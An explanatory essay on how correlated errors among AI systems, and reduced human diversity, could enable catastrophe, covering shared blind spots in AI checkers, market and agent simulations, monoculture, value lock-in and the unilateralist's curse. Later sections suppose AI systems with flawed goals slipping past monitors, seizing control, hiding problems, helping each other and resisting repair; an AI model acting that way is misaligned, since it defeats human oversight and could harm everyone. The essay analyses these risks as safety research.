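Testing a single agent gives little evidence about whether to trust it, so a developer might have several AI systems check each other's work. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of faults. If they fail independently, all three miss a given fault 0.1% of the time (10% × 10% × 10%). If they always miss the same faults, 10% get through, the same as with one checker.

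Checkers that work independently can still miss the same faults, because some faults are harder for all of them to catch. Suppose three checkers each miss 2% of easy faults and 18% of hard ones, and half of all faults are hard. Each checker misses 10% overall, and their failures on any particular fault are independent. About 0.29% of faults get past all three, nearly three times the 0.1% expected if every fault were equally hard, and almost all of those are hard ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) credits this result to Eckhardt and Lee, who studied software written by separate teams. Ghanem expects AI to make the problem worse if the systems that write and check a program learned from the same material, because a pattern that looked normal to the first will probably look normal to the second.

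Security researchers were already warning in 2003 about the danger of a monoculture in computer operating systems. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that decision-makers who all adopt the same algorithm can do worse as a group, even if that algorithm is more accurate than whatever each would have used alone. For example, if every employer ranks applicants with the same software, they all underrate the same applicants. But *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied a different model of hiring and concluded that monoculture probably wouldn't seriously reduce overall welfare in that model.

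### Why adding more systems stops helping

Suppose *N* AI systems each estimate some quantity, and people use the average of their estimates. Let σ² be the variance of one system's error, which measures how widely the error scatters from one question to the next. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two systems. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the average error is then

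(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

To derive this, add up the *N* errors. The variance of the total includes σ² for each system and ρσ² for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of different systems. Averaging divides the total by *N*, which divides its variance by *N*²:

[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²]/*N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The term with *N* comes from mistakes peculiar to each system. One system's overestimate tends to offset another's underestimate, so this term shrinks toward zero as *N* grows. The other term, ρσ², comes from mistakes the systems share, which remain in the average however many systems there are. The table gives an example with σ² = 100.

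| Number of systems | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Slightly correlated (ρ = 0.1) | Strongly correlated (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 55 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.9 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 50.05 |

With a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 systems to 1,000 barely reduces the variance, whereas halving the correlation would nearly halve it. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) applies similar mathematics to AI agents that share a base model, and notes that giving them different prompts doesn't remove the errors common to all of them. The formula also leaves out constant bias. If every system always guesses 10% too high, the average will be 10% too high.

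### How often today's systems fail together

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula above, *N* systems with correlation ρ are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2. With the same correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

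The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that the majority vote would have been right on about 94% if the models had been as accurate individually but had made independent errors. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if errors were independent. Some of those answers may have been defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes in a different task, where the models picked the better of two responses.

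Variety can still be useful when failures are correlated. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defense program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, running 48 AI-written programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent.

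Even so, an average program failed 387 times, while an average group of three that decided by majority vote failed only 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed at all. The other 5,452 must have failed about 415 times each on average, slightly more than the average single program. Most of those trios probably contained two programs with the same bug, which could outvote the third. Variety therefore seems to have protected a majority vote only when no two of the three programs shared a bug.

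### When agreement helps and when it hurts

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models trade in 64 scenarios that varied recent price movements, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They subtracted the part of each model's trading that followed this gap, then measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

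These remainders were more correlated between pairs of models that were more capable on general tests. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. In this test, averaging even an enormous number of models would have removed only about half of the variance, reducing it from 0.021 for a single model to 0.010.

The finding about capability is suggestive, but the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 unrelated pairs would be. Judging by the paper's list of models, only about three pairs shared a provider, which is too few to rule out an effect of sharing one. Ross and colleagues also acknowledge that the remainders aren't all mistakes. Two good models may react alike to an analyst's report because the reaction is sensible.

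Other evidence does suggest that switching providers does little to prevent shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. The models tended to err on the same questions in the same direction, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families. A likely reason, suggested by Ghanem, is that different companies train their models on much of the same public text.

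Agreement among similar AI agents can make a market more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated markets in an asset whose true value began at 100, jumped to 120 and then fell to 90. Each market contained copies of one AI model alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As AI agents replaced the random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value for all three models tested. The agents had sound information about the asset's value, so they all noticed when the price was wrong and traded to correct it.

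In another version, every agent read eight comments per round falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. Prices became less accurate with each AI agent that replaced a random trader. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. When the agents had read ordinary mixed commentary, their trades had always moved the price toward the true value. With the false commentary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

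Each market in the experiment contained only one AI model, so the results don't show whether a mixture would have coped better. Ross and colleagues give a mathematical reason to doubt that it would. Suppose that an agent's unexplained trading has a variance of 100, of which 30 comes from habits of its model family, 20 from circumstances that affect every agent, and 50 from the agent alone. In a huge market with one model family, the agents' individual variance averages out, leaving the 30 and the 20. With many families, the 30 averages out as well, but the 20 remains. False commentary that every agent reads increases this shared variance, and using more model families doesn't reduce it.

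That calculation assumes all the families respond to the commentary in the same way. If some distrusted unsupported claims, they could trade against the error. A mixture would then be valuable, but only because its members judged the evidence differently.

### Measuring the differences that matter

Measuring how differently two models work would capture variety better than comparing their providers' names. Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to estimate this difference from text alone in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They used a program that compresses files by finding patterns in them. If two models' answers have patterns in common, the program can store them in less space together than separately.

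Suppose two answers take up 400 and 500 bytes when compressed separately and 800 when compressed together. The measure subtracts the smaller separate size from the combined size, which leaves the 400 bytes that the second answer adds to the first. It then divides by the larger separate size, giving a distance of (800 − 400)/500 = 0.8. If the two took up only 600 bytes together, the distance would be 0.4.

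Length and choice of characters also affect this number, so Tieman and Markou scrambled each answer 20 times and repeated the comparison. They kept only the part of the distance that the scrambled text couldn't predict. This part reflects the answers' order and structure, which they treat as indirect evidence of how the models produced them.

They took this measurement from 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. Among pairs with similar capability and answers equally similar in meaning, those whose answers differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on every benchmark, with an average correlation of −0.216. Difference in meaning had a correlation of only −0.019 when capability was held fixed, which is indistinguishable from zero. So two models' answers can differ quite a bit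 in meaning while the models still tend to make the same mistakes.

The effect is modest. Squaring the correlation of −0.216 suggests that the measure accounts for less than 5% of the variation in shared errors, and the correlation was weaker, at −0.128 and −0.106, with two better ways of measuring meaning. Choosing models for structural variety still had some practical value. Groups of five chosen this way gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups, and slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6.

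These results are consistent with the finding that a shared provider hardly matters, because two companies can build similar models and one company can build two quite different ones. They are also consistent with the finding about capability. Tieman and Markou held capability constant, so correlation could still rise with capability in general while varying among equally capable models.

The sources disagree more about the remedy. Ross and colleagues think that buying models from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated behavior, while Tieman and Markou call for a larger number of diverse models. Variety prevented one wrong answer in ten, which is consistent with both views because it helped but left most of the errors. Researchers could settle the question by choosing traders for structural variety and showing them the false commentary. The benchmarks can't predict the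 outcome in such a market because they had fixed answers and the models didn't interact.

Using weaker models to reduce correlation could also backfire. Two checkers that are each wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, are both wrong on 5.5% of questions. Two checkers that are each wrong 30% of the time, with a correlation of only 0.1, are both wrong on 11.1%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes this point more generally and adds that looking for contradictions in models' answers can expose some errors, but not a mistake that all the models make consistently.

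Ghanem suggests adding checks that don't depend on a language model's judgment. A mathematical proof can rule out certain faults in a program, and conventional software can search for others. These methods don't share a language model's blind spots, but they catch only the kinds of fault they were designed for. If the people who commissioned the program asked for the wrong thing, the program can pass every check and still be dangerous.

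### Do similar answers mean similar failures?

The best-known evidence that AI systems are alike concerns creative writing and advice. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models and gave detailed results for 25. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and scored their similarity. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. For 79% of prompts, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 80%. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models overwhelmingly compared it to a river. The researchers warn that a group of models may offer less variety than it appears to.

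*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that Jiang and colleagues' comparison made the models look more alike than they were. Jiang and colleagues had compared these scores with the similarity of answers to *unrelated* prompts, which is very low. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% still scored above 80%. The original answers scored that high two to three times as often, so the effect is real but much smaller than it first seemed.

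Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models might be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting the models for the work of a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of variety, although the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

When AI models produce similar metaphors for time, that is weak evidence of shared failure, because no metaphor for time is wrong. Tieman and Markou used the same kind of prompts and found that similarity of meaning was a poor guide to shared mistakes. The Hivemind results are more relevant to whether AI will narrow human thought, which is a separate danger.

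### Models that learn from each other's text

Variety may also matter over time. Developers now train AI systems partly on text written by earlier ones, so an error or omission can pass from one generation to the next. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether several models would withstand this better than one. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally for the next round of training.

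After each of ten rounds, the models were tested on how well they predicted real Wikipedia text. The single model started best because it was trained on all the text, but it deteriorated quickly, and its average performance was the best only over the first two or three rounds. The group of 16 started badly because each model was trained on a sixteenth of the text, but it later improved. Over all ten rounds, the group of four did best on average.

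A model that trains only on its own output can't recover what it has lost, but in a group, another model may still produce it. Part of the benefit might come from each model training on less of the bad text, but Hodel and West checked this and concluded that it couldn't explain all of it.

Variety helped more with larger models, for which 16 copies did best over ten rounds. It still helped when the researchers replaced a tenth of the generated text with real text in every round. But the largest models in the experiment had about 350 million parameters (adjustable numbers), a tiny fraction of what leading systems have, and companies can filter their training data and keep adding human writing. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how quickly real AI systems would decline than of a monoculture's potential to look best in short tests and fail later.

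### What a shared model could cost

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) simulated AI agents handling customers' business and calculated how much a firm would have to set aside to cover its losses in 99% of cases. For a single agent, this was $2,245, although the average loss was $59. With 256 agents that failed independently, the firm would need $153 per agent, because bad results for some would usually coincide with good results for others. If all 256 shared a base model, it would need $782 per agent, or about $200,000 in total instead of $39,000.

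Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration, so the fivefold difference isn't an estimate for any real firm. A firm also couldn't reach the lower figure just by using agents from many companies, because different companies' models make correlated errors too.

The more agents share a model, the more attractive a target it also becomes, because attacking many identical agents costs little more than attacking a few. Suppose an attack costs $1 million to develop and steals $5,000 from each agent it works on. Against agents with different weaknesses, it might work on only 50, bringing in $250,000 and losing the attacker money. It would bring in $50 million if it worked on 10,000 identical agents.

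### What could make a shared failure an existential risk?

Nothing in these experiments comes close to threatening humanity. The 2010 Flash Crash, which Ross and colleagues cite as an earlier case of similar programs failing together, briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. But it left factories, power stations and people unharmed, so the economy still worked and prices could recover. A shared failure would become an existential risk only if it did harm that people couldn't undo and spread so far that no unaffected group could stop it or rebuild afterward.

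Money set aside for losses doesn't protect against that kind of harm. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, with human review as the only safeguard, an irreversible event such as a large unrecoverable transfer still occurred in about one session in 1,500, which would mean roughly 660 events a year at a million sessions a year. They conclude that people have to make such actions impossible beforehand, because monitoring can't reverse them and spreading the risk can't remove the part that all the agents share. A firm could survive 660 lost transfers, but a single release of a sufficiently deadly engineered virus could cause human extinction.

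Shared failure could be more dangerous among the AIs that check other systems. Suppose 1% of new AI systems have a flaw that would lead them to seize control, and three other AIs examine each system before its release. If 0.1% of such flaws get past all three, the chance of releasing at least one dangerous system among 100 is about 0.1%. If shared blind spots let 5% get past all three, the chance is about 5%. People can improve the checks on ordinary products after the first accident, but they might never be able to do so after a successful takeover.

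The same flaw could be present in the AIs already at work. If copies of one model ran power grids, laboratories and weapons, a fault in the model's goals could lead all of them to act against people under the same conditions. This would be worse than an ordinary bug, because capable agents could hide the problem, help each other and resist repair. Tieman and Markou cite the attack on Hugging Face as a warning that nearly identical agents can fail together, since few of the agents involved refused to take part. That attack did limited damage, and people could still investigate it and change the systems afterward.

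Even systems that escaped a shared failure would protect people only if they could act in time. A reliable AI that notices a takeover can't do much if it has no authority to shut anything down. A separately designed backup for the power grid is useful only if the failed system can't disable it.

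## Could a loss of human diversity endanger humanity?

When AI systems all make the same mistake, people may still notice it, because they think differently from AIs and from one another. They are less likely to notice if they all take their opinions from the same few AIs. A loss of human diversity could do harm in four ways: everyone could have the same weakness, useful skills could die out, people could try fewer new ideas, and one set of values could become permanent before anyone discovered what was wrong with it. Some of these could contribute to human extinction, while others would leave people alive but with a much worse future than they could have had.

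### A weakness everyone shares

A farmer who plants a single variety of wheat can lose the whole crop to one disease. The Berkley Center's *How a Culture Dies*, an opinion piece by a Georgetown University teacher, applies this comparison to globalization, which it describes as building one worldwide culture. This is only an analogy, but the same reasoning applies to AI checkers that miss the same faults. Ten isolated societies are very unlikely to all adopt customs that destroy them, but if they share one culture, a single bad custom could destroy them all. This assumes that each isolated society can destroy only itself, which isn't true of a society with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

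The economist Robin Hanson thinks most of the merging of cultures has already happened. In *Our Big Oops*, he writes that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones, and then a single dominant elite culture. He also thinks cultures now seldom die out, so harmful customs can persist. He expects several centuries of decline but not extinction, because some groups have stayed different. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a critical forum post, quotes him as saying that the Amish and Mennonites will keep doubling every twenty years until they dominate, and that this is "not existential".

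A shared culture therefore seems unlikely to cause extinction by itself, but shared judgment about something lethal is more worrying. If every government relied on AI advisers with the same blind spot, they could all approve the same unsafe technology, and there might be no dissenting country to warn the rest.

### Skills nobody practices

If people stopped teaching a skill today, the youngest people who had it would retire in about forty years. Written instructions might not be enough to bring it back. *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people depend on inherited practices without necessarily knowing why they work. Someone writing down such a practice could easily leave out an essential step.

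There is little evidence that AI is causing losses on this scale. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that followed people over time and linked AI use to reduced cognitive activity. But people who think less hard with AI's help may still be able to do the task without it, and a society loses a skill only when almost nobody has it.

Losing skills would endanger humanity only if some other disaster struck, such as a failure of the AIs that ran farms and power grids. Humanity could recover if a few communities could still grow food without those AIs. Otherwise, the disaster might cause extinction or leave the survivors permanently unable to rebuild.

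### Do varied groups find better answers?

People with different ideas can also correct one another. Suppose two people guess 8 and 14 for a number that is actually 10. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The average of their guesses is 11, which has a squared error of only 1. The difference of 9 equals the variance of the guesses, because each is 3 away from 11.

This always works. Let *t* be the true value, *x* any one guess and *m* the average of all the guesses. Each error, *x* − *t*, is the sum of (*x* − *m*) and (*m* − *t*), so its square is

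(*x* − *t*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *t*)².

Averaged over all the guesses, the middle term is zero, because guesses above *m* cancel those below it. Rearranging gives

the crowd's squared error = the average individual squared error − the variance of the guesses.

If the person who guessed 8 had guessed 12 instead, both people would have been as accurate as before. But the crowd's guess would have been 13, with a squared error of 9 instead of 1. A group can therefore become less accurate even if none of its members does.

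In *Making the Difference* (2007), the political scientist Scott Page concludes that diversity matters as much as accuracy when a group makes predictions. The two count equally in the formula, but adding diversity doesn't always help. If the guesses were 8 and 20, the variance would rise from 9 to 36, but the average individual error would rise from 10 to 52, and the crowd's error would be 16. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticizes how Page has used this result, along with a bolder one about solving problems.

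In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Page reported the bolder result that a team of randomly chosen problem solvers could beat a team of the individually best ones. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Their simulated solvers looked for the highest point they could reach on a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Each solver had three step sizes between 1 and 12. It checked the position each step would lead to, moved if that position was higher, and stopped when none of the three was. A teammate then continued from that position, and the team stopped when no member could get any higher.

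Across 1,000 such rings, nine randomly chosen solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine best. The random team won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers tended to use the same steps, so they got stuck in the same places. On one ring, all nine had both 4 and 12 among their three steps.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Her example has six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six. Ten thousand rolls will produce at least fifty copies of the best solver, so a team of the "best fifty" is one solver copied fifty times. The theorem assumes that no solver always succeeds alone, that all six together always do, and that copies are no better than the original. The varied team wins only because these assumptions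 guarantee it. Thompson also pointed out that employers can't hire fifty copies of one applicant.

She also challenged the simulation. When she made teams as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, not diversity.

*Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* replies that the answer depends on how one measures diversity. Hong and Page had compared solvers' steps position by position, so they rated (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though both contain the same three steps. Grim and colleagues instead built teams that covered as many step sizes as possible, and these teams clearly beat the random ones. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects most of Thompson's objections but considers her discussion of randomness valuable.

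The defenders seem right about why the random teams won, and Thompson seems right that the theorem proves very little about hiring. Grim and colleagues found a more important limit, which is that a solver that does well on a completely random ring has been lucky, and its steps won't help on the next ring. When the researchers made neighboring positions similar in height, skill carried over between rings, and teams of the best solvers did slightly better than random teams. When solvers could choose from a wider range of steps, the random teams won again. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that such models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, still thinks the theorem is relevant to democracy.

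In an emergency, it may be enough for one group to find the answer. Suppose twenty research groups each have a 10% chance of finding a way to stop a virus that would otherwise kill everyone. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰) if they work on unrelated ideas, but only 10% if they all pursue the same idea. A loss of variety could therefore lead to extinction if people needed a particular discovery by a deadline. Without a deadline, fewer independent attempts would usually just slow progress.

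Variety also depends on who talks to whom. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) simulated groups of people who differed in what they knew. In the long run, a group did best when each person's neighbors had similar knowledge, because this preserved variety across the group. When people differed in ability instead, the group did best when neighbors had different abilities. An AI that gives everyone the same information could reduce variety even if it makes each person better informed.

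### Is AI making people more alike?

Several experiments suggest that using AI makes people's writing and ideas more alike. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from an AI made individual stories better but more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found that people's essays were less varied when they wrote with an AI. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used AI to brainstorm had more similar ideas as a group, though each felt more productive.

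If each person gains from using AI while the group loses variety, nobody has much reason to stop using it. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a similar finding that AI use multiplied individual scientists' output and citations by three to five but narrowed the range of topics scientists studied overall. A narrower range of research is more worrying than similar short stories, because science is one of the main ways people find out that they are wrong.

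Abdulhai and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. A random 55 of the participants were allowed to use an AI. Among people who had the AI write much of the essay, nearly 70% more essays took a neutral position. Those people were also more likely to call their essay uncreative and unlike their own voice. But participants with access to the AI chose how heavily to use it, and people without strong opinions may be more likely to rely on it heavily, so the AI may not have caused the whole difference.

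Their second test avoids that problem. They had three AI models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using the same expert feedback the writers had received. The writers' own revisions were small and went in different directions, while the models' were larger and moved the essays in the same direction, whichever company's model made them. This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model told to fix the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and added that America wouldn't be ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

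Other studies found more similar language but not more similar ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied programs submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science website. The code became more similar in wording, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches did. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which Sourati and colleagues found that AI made the writing more uniform and less complex but left its core content the same.

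The size of the effect outside experiments is also uncertain. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that when an AI rewrote research abstracts, it removed many of the traces of the authors' native languages. The study treats this as an upper limit, because not all authors use AI, and those who do seldom have it rewrite everything. The effect is also hard to measure. Researchers often turn texts into lists of numbers and compare those, as Abdulhai and colleagues did in their analysis of revisions. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that a common score for such comparisons depends on the length of the texts.

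The evidence that AI makes writing more uniform is fairly strong, but the evidence about ideas is mixed. One possible reason is that Kaggle contestants get a score and gain from finding an approach that beats everyone else's, while someone writing about money and happiness gets no such feedback. Most moral and political questions offer no such feedback either.

### How an error could become permanent

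A loss of variety is much more dangerous if people can't reverse it. Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change certain values or institutions any longer, even if they prove mistaken. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could cause lock-in through a feedback loop in which AIs learn what people believe and repeat it to them, people become more confident in those beliefs, and the AIs learn from that confidence.

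In the mathematical model, *n* people each make noisy observations of a quantity and tell an AI what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes that person's own belief. Let *a* be how much the AI trusts each person and *b* how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of a piece of evidence by *nab*.

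With 100 people, and *a* and *b* both at 0.1, *nab* is 1. If *nab* is 0.9, old evidence fades to about half a percent of its original weight after 50 round trips, so new observations can correct early mistakes. If *nab* is 1.1, old evidence grows to about 117 times its original weight by then, and new observations can't outweigh it. Qiu and colleagues proved that when *nab* is above 1, the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer.

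"Wrong" here means anything other than exactly right, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the error would be large. The theorem also assumes that people never realize they are hearing their own opinions repeated. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, or knowledge that AIs acquire independently of people, could counteract lock-in.

They also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents playing people, who repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that based its opinions on theirs. The four topics came from an internet debate forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. The agents began with varied opinions, but on every topic they converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, all the agents ran on the same small model, and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the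 topics. The simulation shows how such a loop could work, but it isn't good evidence that people would behave the same way.

Qiu and colleagues analyzed about a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the users' messages were, focusing on ideas related to morality, politics or religion. Variety in these ideas fell among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

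Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. The messages show what people asked about, which may differ from what they believed. People might have asked an AI about fewer moral questions because they had found other uses for it. The study gives some reason to look for a feedback loop, but it is far from showing that human values are locking in.

Lock-in could be an existential risk even if it killed no one. If a powerful government had made the values of 1700 permanent, people might still have become rich and healthy, but slavery might never have ended. Of the four dangers, lock-in is the most likely to cause a permanent loss of potential without extinction.

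### Is lasting disagreement worth having?

Leibo and colleagues criticize what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up with the same values. They think many AI safety researchers take this for granted, whereas they treat lasting disagreement as normal. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing together a large quilt of many colors, and also draw on earlier thinkers, including Stuart Hampshire, Chantal Mouffe and Michael Walzer.

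Leibo and colleagues argue that courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together without any need for shared values. Someone who loses a lawsuit may think the judge was wrong and still accept the ruling. Leibo and colleagues would therefore let different communities shape the AIs they use and divide authority over AI among many institutions. They fear that trying to give AI one correct set of values would become coercive, because it would treat anyone who disagreed as mistaken.

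Critics might call this relativism. Leibo and colleagues reply that a quilt needs strong stitching whatever its pattern, and that people can study carefully which institutions keep the peace. That is a good answer to the fear that communities could treat each other however they like. But it is less helpful to someone whose own community treats them cruelly, since communities can be at peace with each other while one of them abuses its members. Leibo and colleagues also decline to assume that people will converge even on factual questions, which seems to go too far. If one town thinks its water is safe and another knows that this water contains lead, the first town's belief adds variety but has no other value.

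Page, though enthusiastic about diversity, makes a similar point about engineering. An engineer trying to improve a car's fuel efficiency will probably benefit from thinking about the weight of its parts, but not their color. Some differences are useful because they carry information, but others are just mistakes.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, starts from the opposite ideal, in which most people come to hold the right moral view and act on it. The future would then probably be very good, and convergence would be dangerous only if people converged on the wrong view. But Moorhouse and MacAskill don't expect people to converge on the right view, even with superintelligent advisers. People now agree on the value of things like health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal. They have also done little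 moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more.

They also doubt that moral progress will continue by itself. Much of it happened because people who had been wronged protested. Farmed chickens can't protest, and people may one day design digital minds that never complain, even if they are mistreated. A society could then lock in a serious moral error without any objection from its victims.

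Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a very good future is for *some* people to find the right values and trade with everyone else. Suppose four groups with different values each control a quarter of all resources, and only one group has the right values. Without trade, that group can make a quarter of the future go well. Giving everything to one group at random would do equally well on average, since it has a one-in-four chance of picking the right one. But groups that keep their shares can trade. If the group with the right values cares mostly about distant galaxies and the others care mostly about Earth, it can trade its share of Earth for far more than a quarter of the galaxies.

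The two sides disagree about whether there is a moral truth to find, but both have reason to oppose an early lock-in. Leibo and colleagues would regard it as coercion, and Moorhouse and MacAskill list it among the things that could rule out a very good future. Even someone fairly confident in today's values has reason to wait. Suppose those values have a 70% chance of being right, and another century of argument would raise that to 90%. Waiting then gives a better chance of success than locking them in now, as long as the risk of a fatal disaster during that century is below about 22%.

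## When does diversity make catastrophe more likely?

Taking another century to find better values makes sense only if nobody destroys civilization in the meantime, and diversity can make it more likely that somebody will. When many people or AIs can each cause a disaster, everyone's safety may depend on whichever of them has the worst judgment or intentions.

### When one mistake is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed how this can happen even if everyone means well. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the most optimistic one thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and goes ahead, which affects the whole world. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which means that if several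 agents can each take an action alone, and each relies on its own judgment, they will take harmful actions too often.

Suppose *N* agents judge independently, and each has a probability *p* of mistaking a disastrous act for a good one. All of them judge correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *p* is 5%, the chance of disaster is 40% with 10 agents and over 99% with 100. If all the agents shared a single judgment, the chance would be 5% however many there were.

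This is consistent with the idea that varied groups make better guesses, because the two results concern different ways of deciding. In the earlier example, guesses of 8 and 14 averaged 11, close to the true value of 10. If the person with the highest guess had decided for the group, the group would have acted on 14. Adding people tends to make the average more accurate, but it also raises the highest guess.

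In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought in rabbits, and only one had to misjudge the risk for this damage to occur.

The same problem arises in reverse when any member of a group can block something good. If ten countries must all ratify a treaty, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails about 40% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent therefore prevents reckless actions but also blocks many useful ones.

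### Disagreeing without acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. One is for the agents to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although this may be impossible if the information is itself dangerous. For example, scientists who have made a virus more contagious would reveal their method if they asked everyone whether to publish it.

An agent can also allow for the curse itself. If it is about to do something that others could have done and didn't, it should consider that it may just be the most optimistic. In one of the paper's models, a lone agent should act whenever its estimate of an action's value is above zero, but if there are four agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 1, the size of a typical error in that model. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* similarly argues that the curse doesn't affect all agents alike. But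 to correct for it properly, an agent needs some idea of how many others could act and how often they make mistakes.

Finally, agents can leave the decision to the group. Any rule that gives the decision to one member would remove the curse, even an arbitrary rule such as "the tallest person decides", but a majority vote also protects against that member's mistakes. If ten agents each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least six are wrong is about three in a million. Voting works this well only if the agents form their opinions independently, so the remedy depends on diversity of opinion and removes only the agents' freedom to act on their opinions alone.

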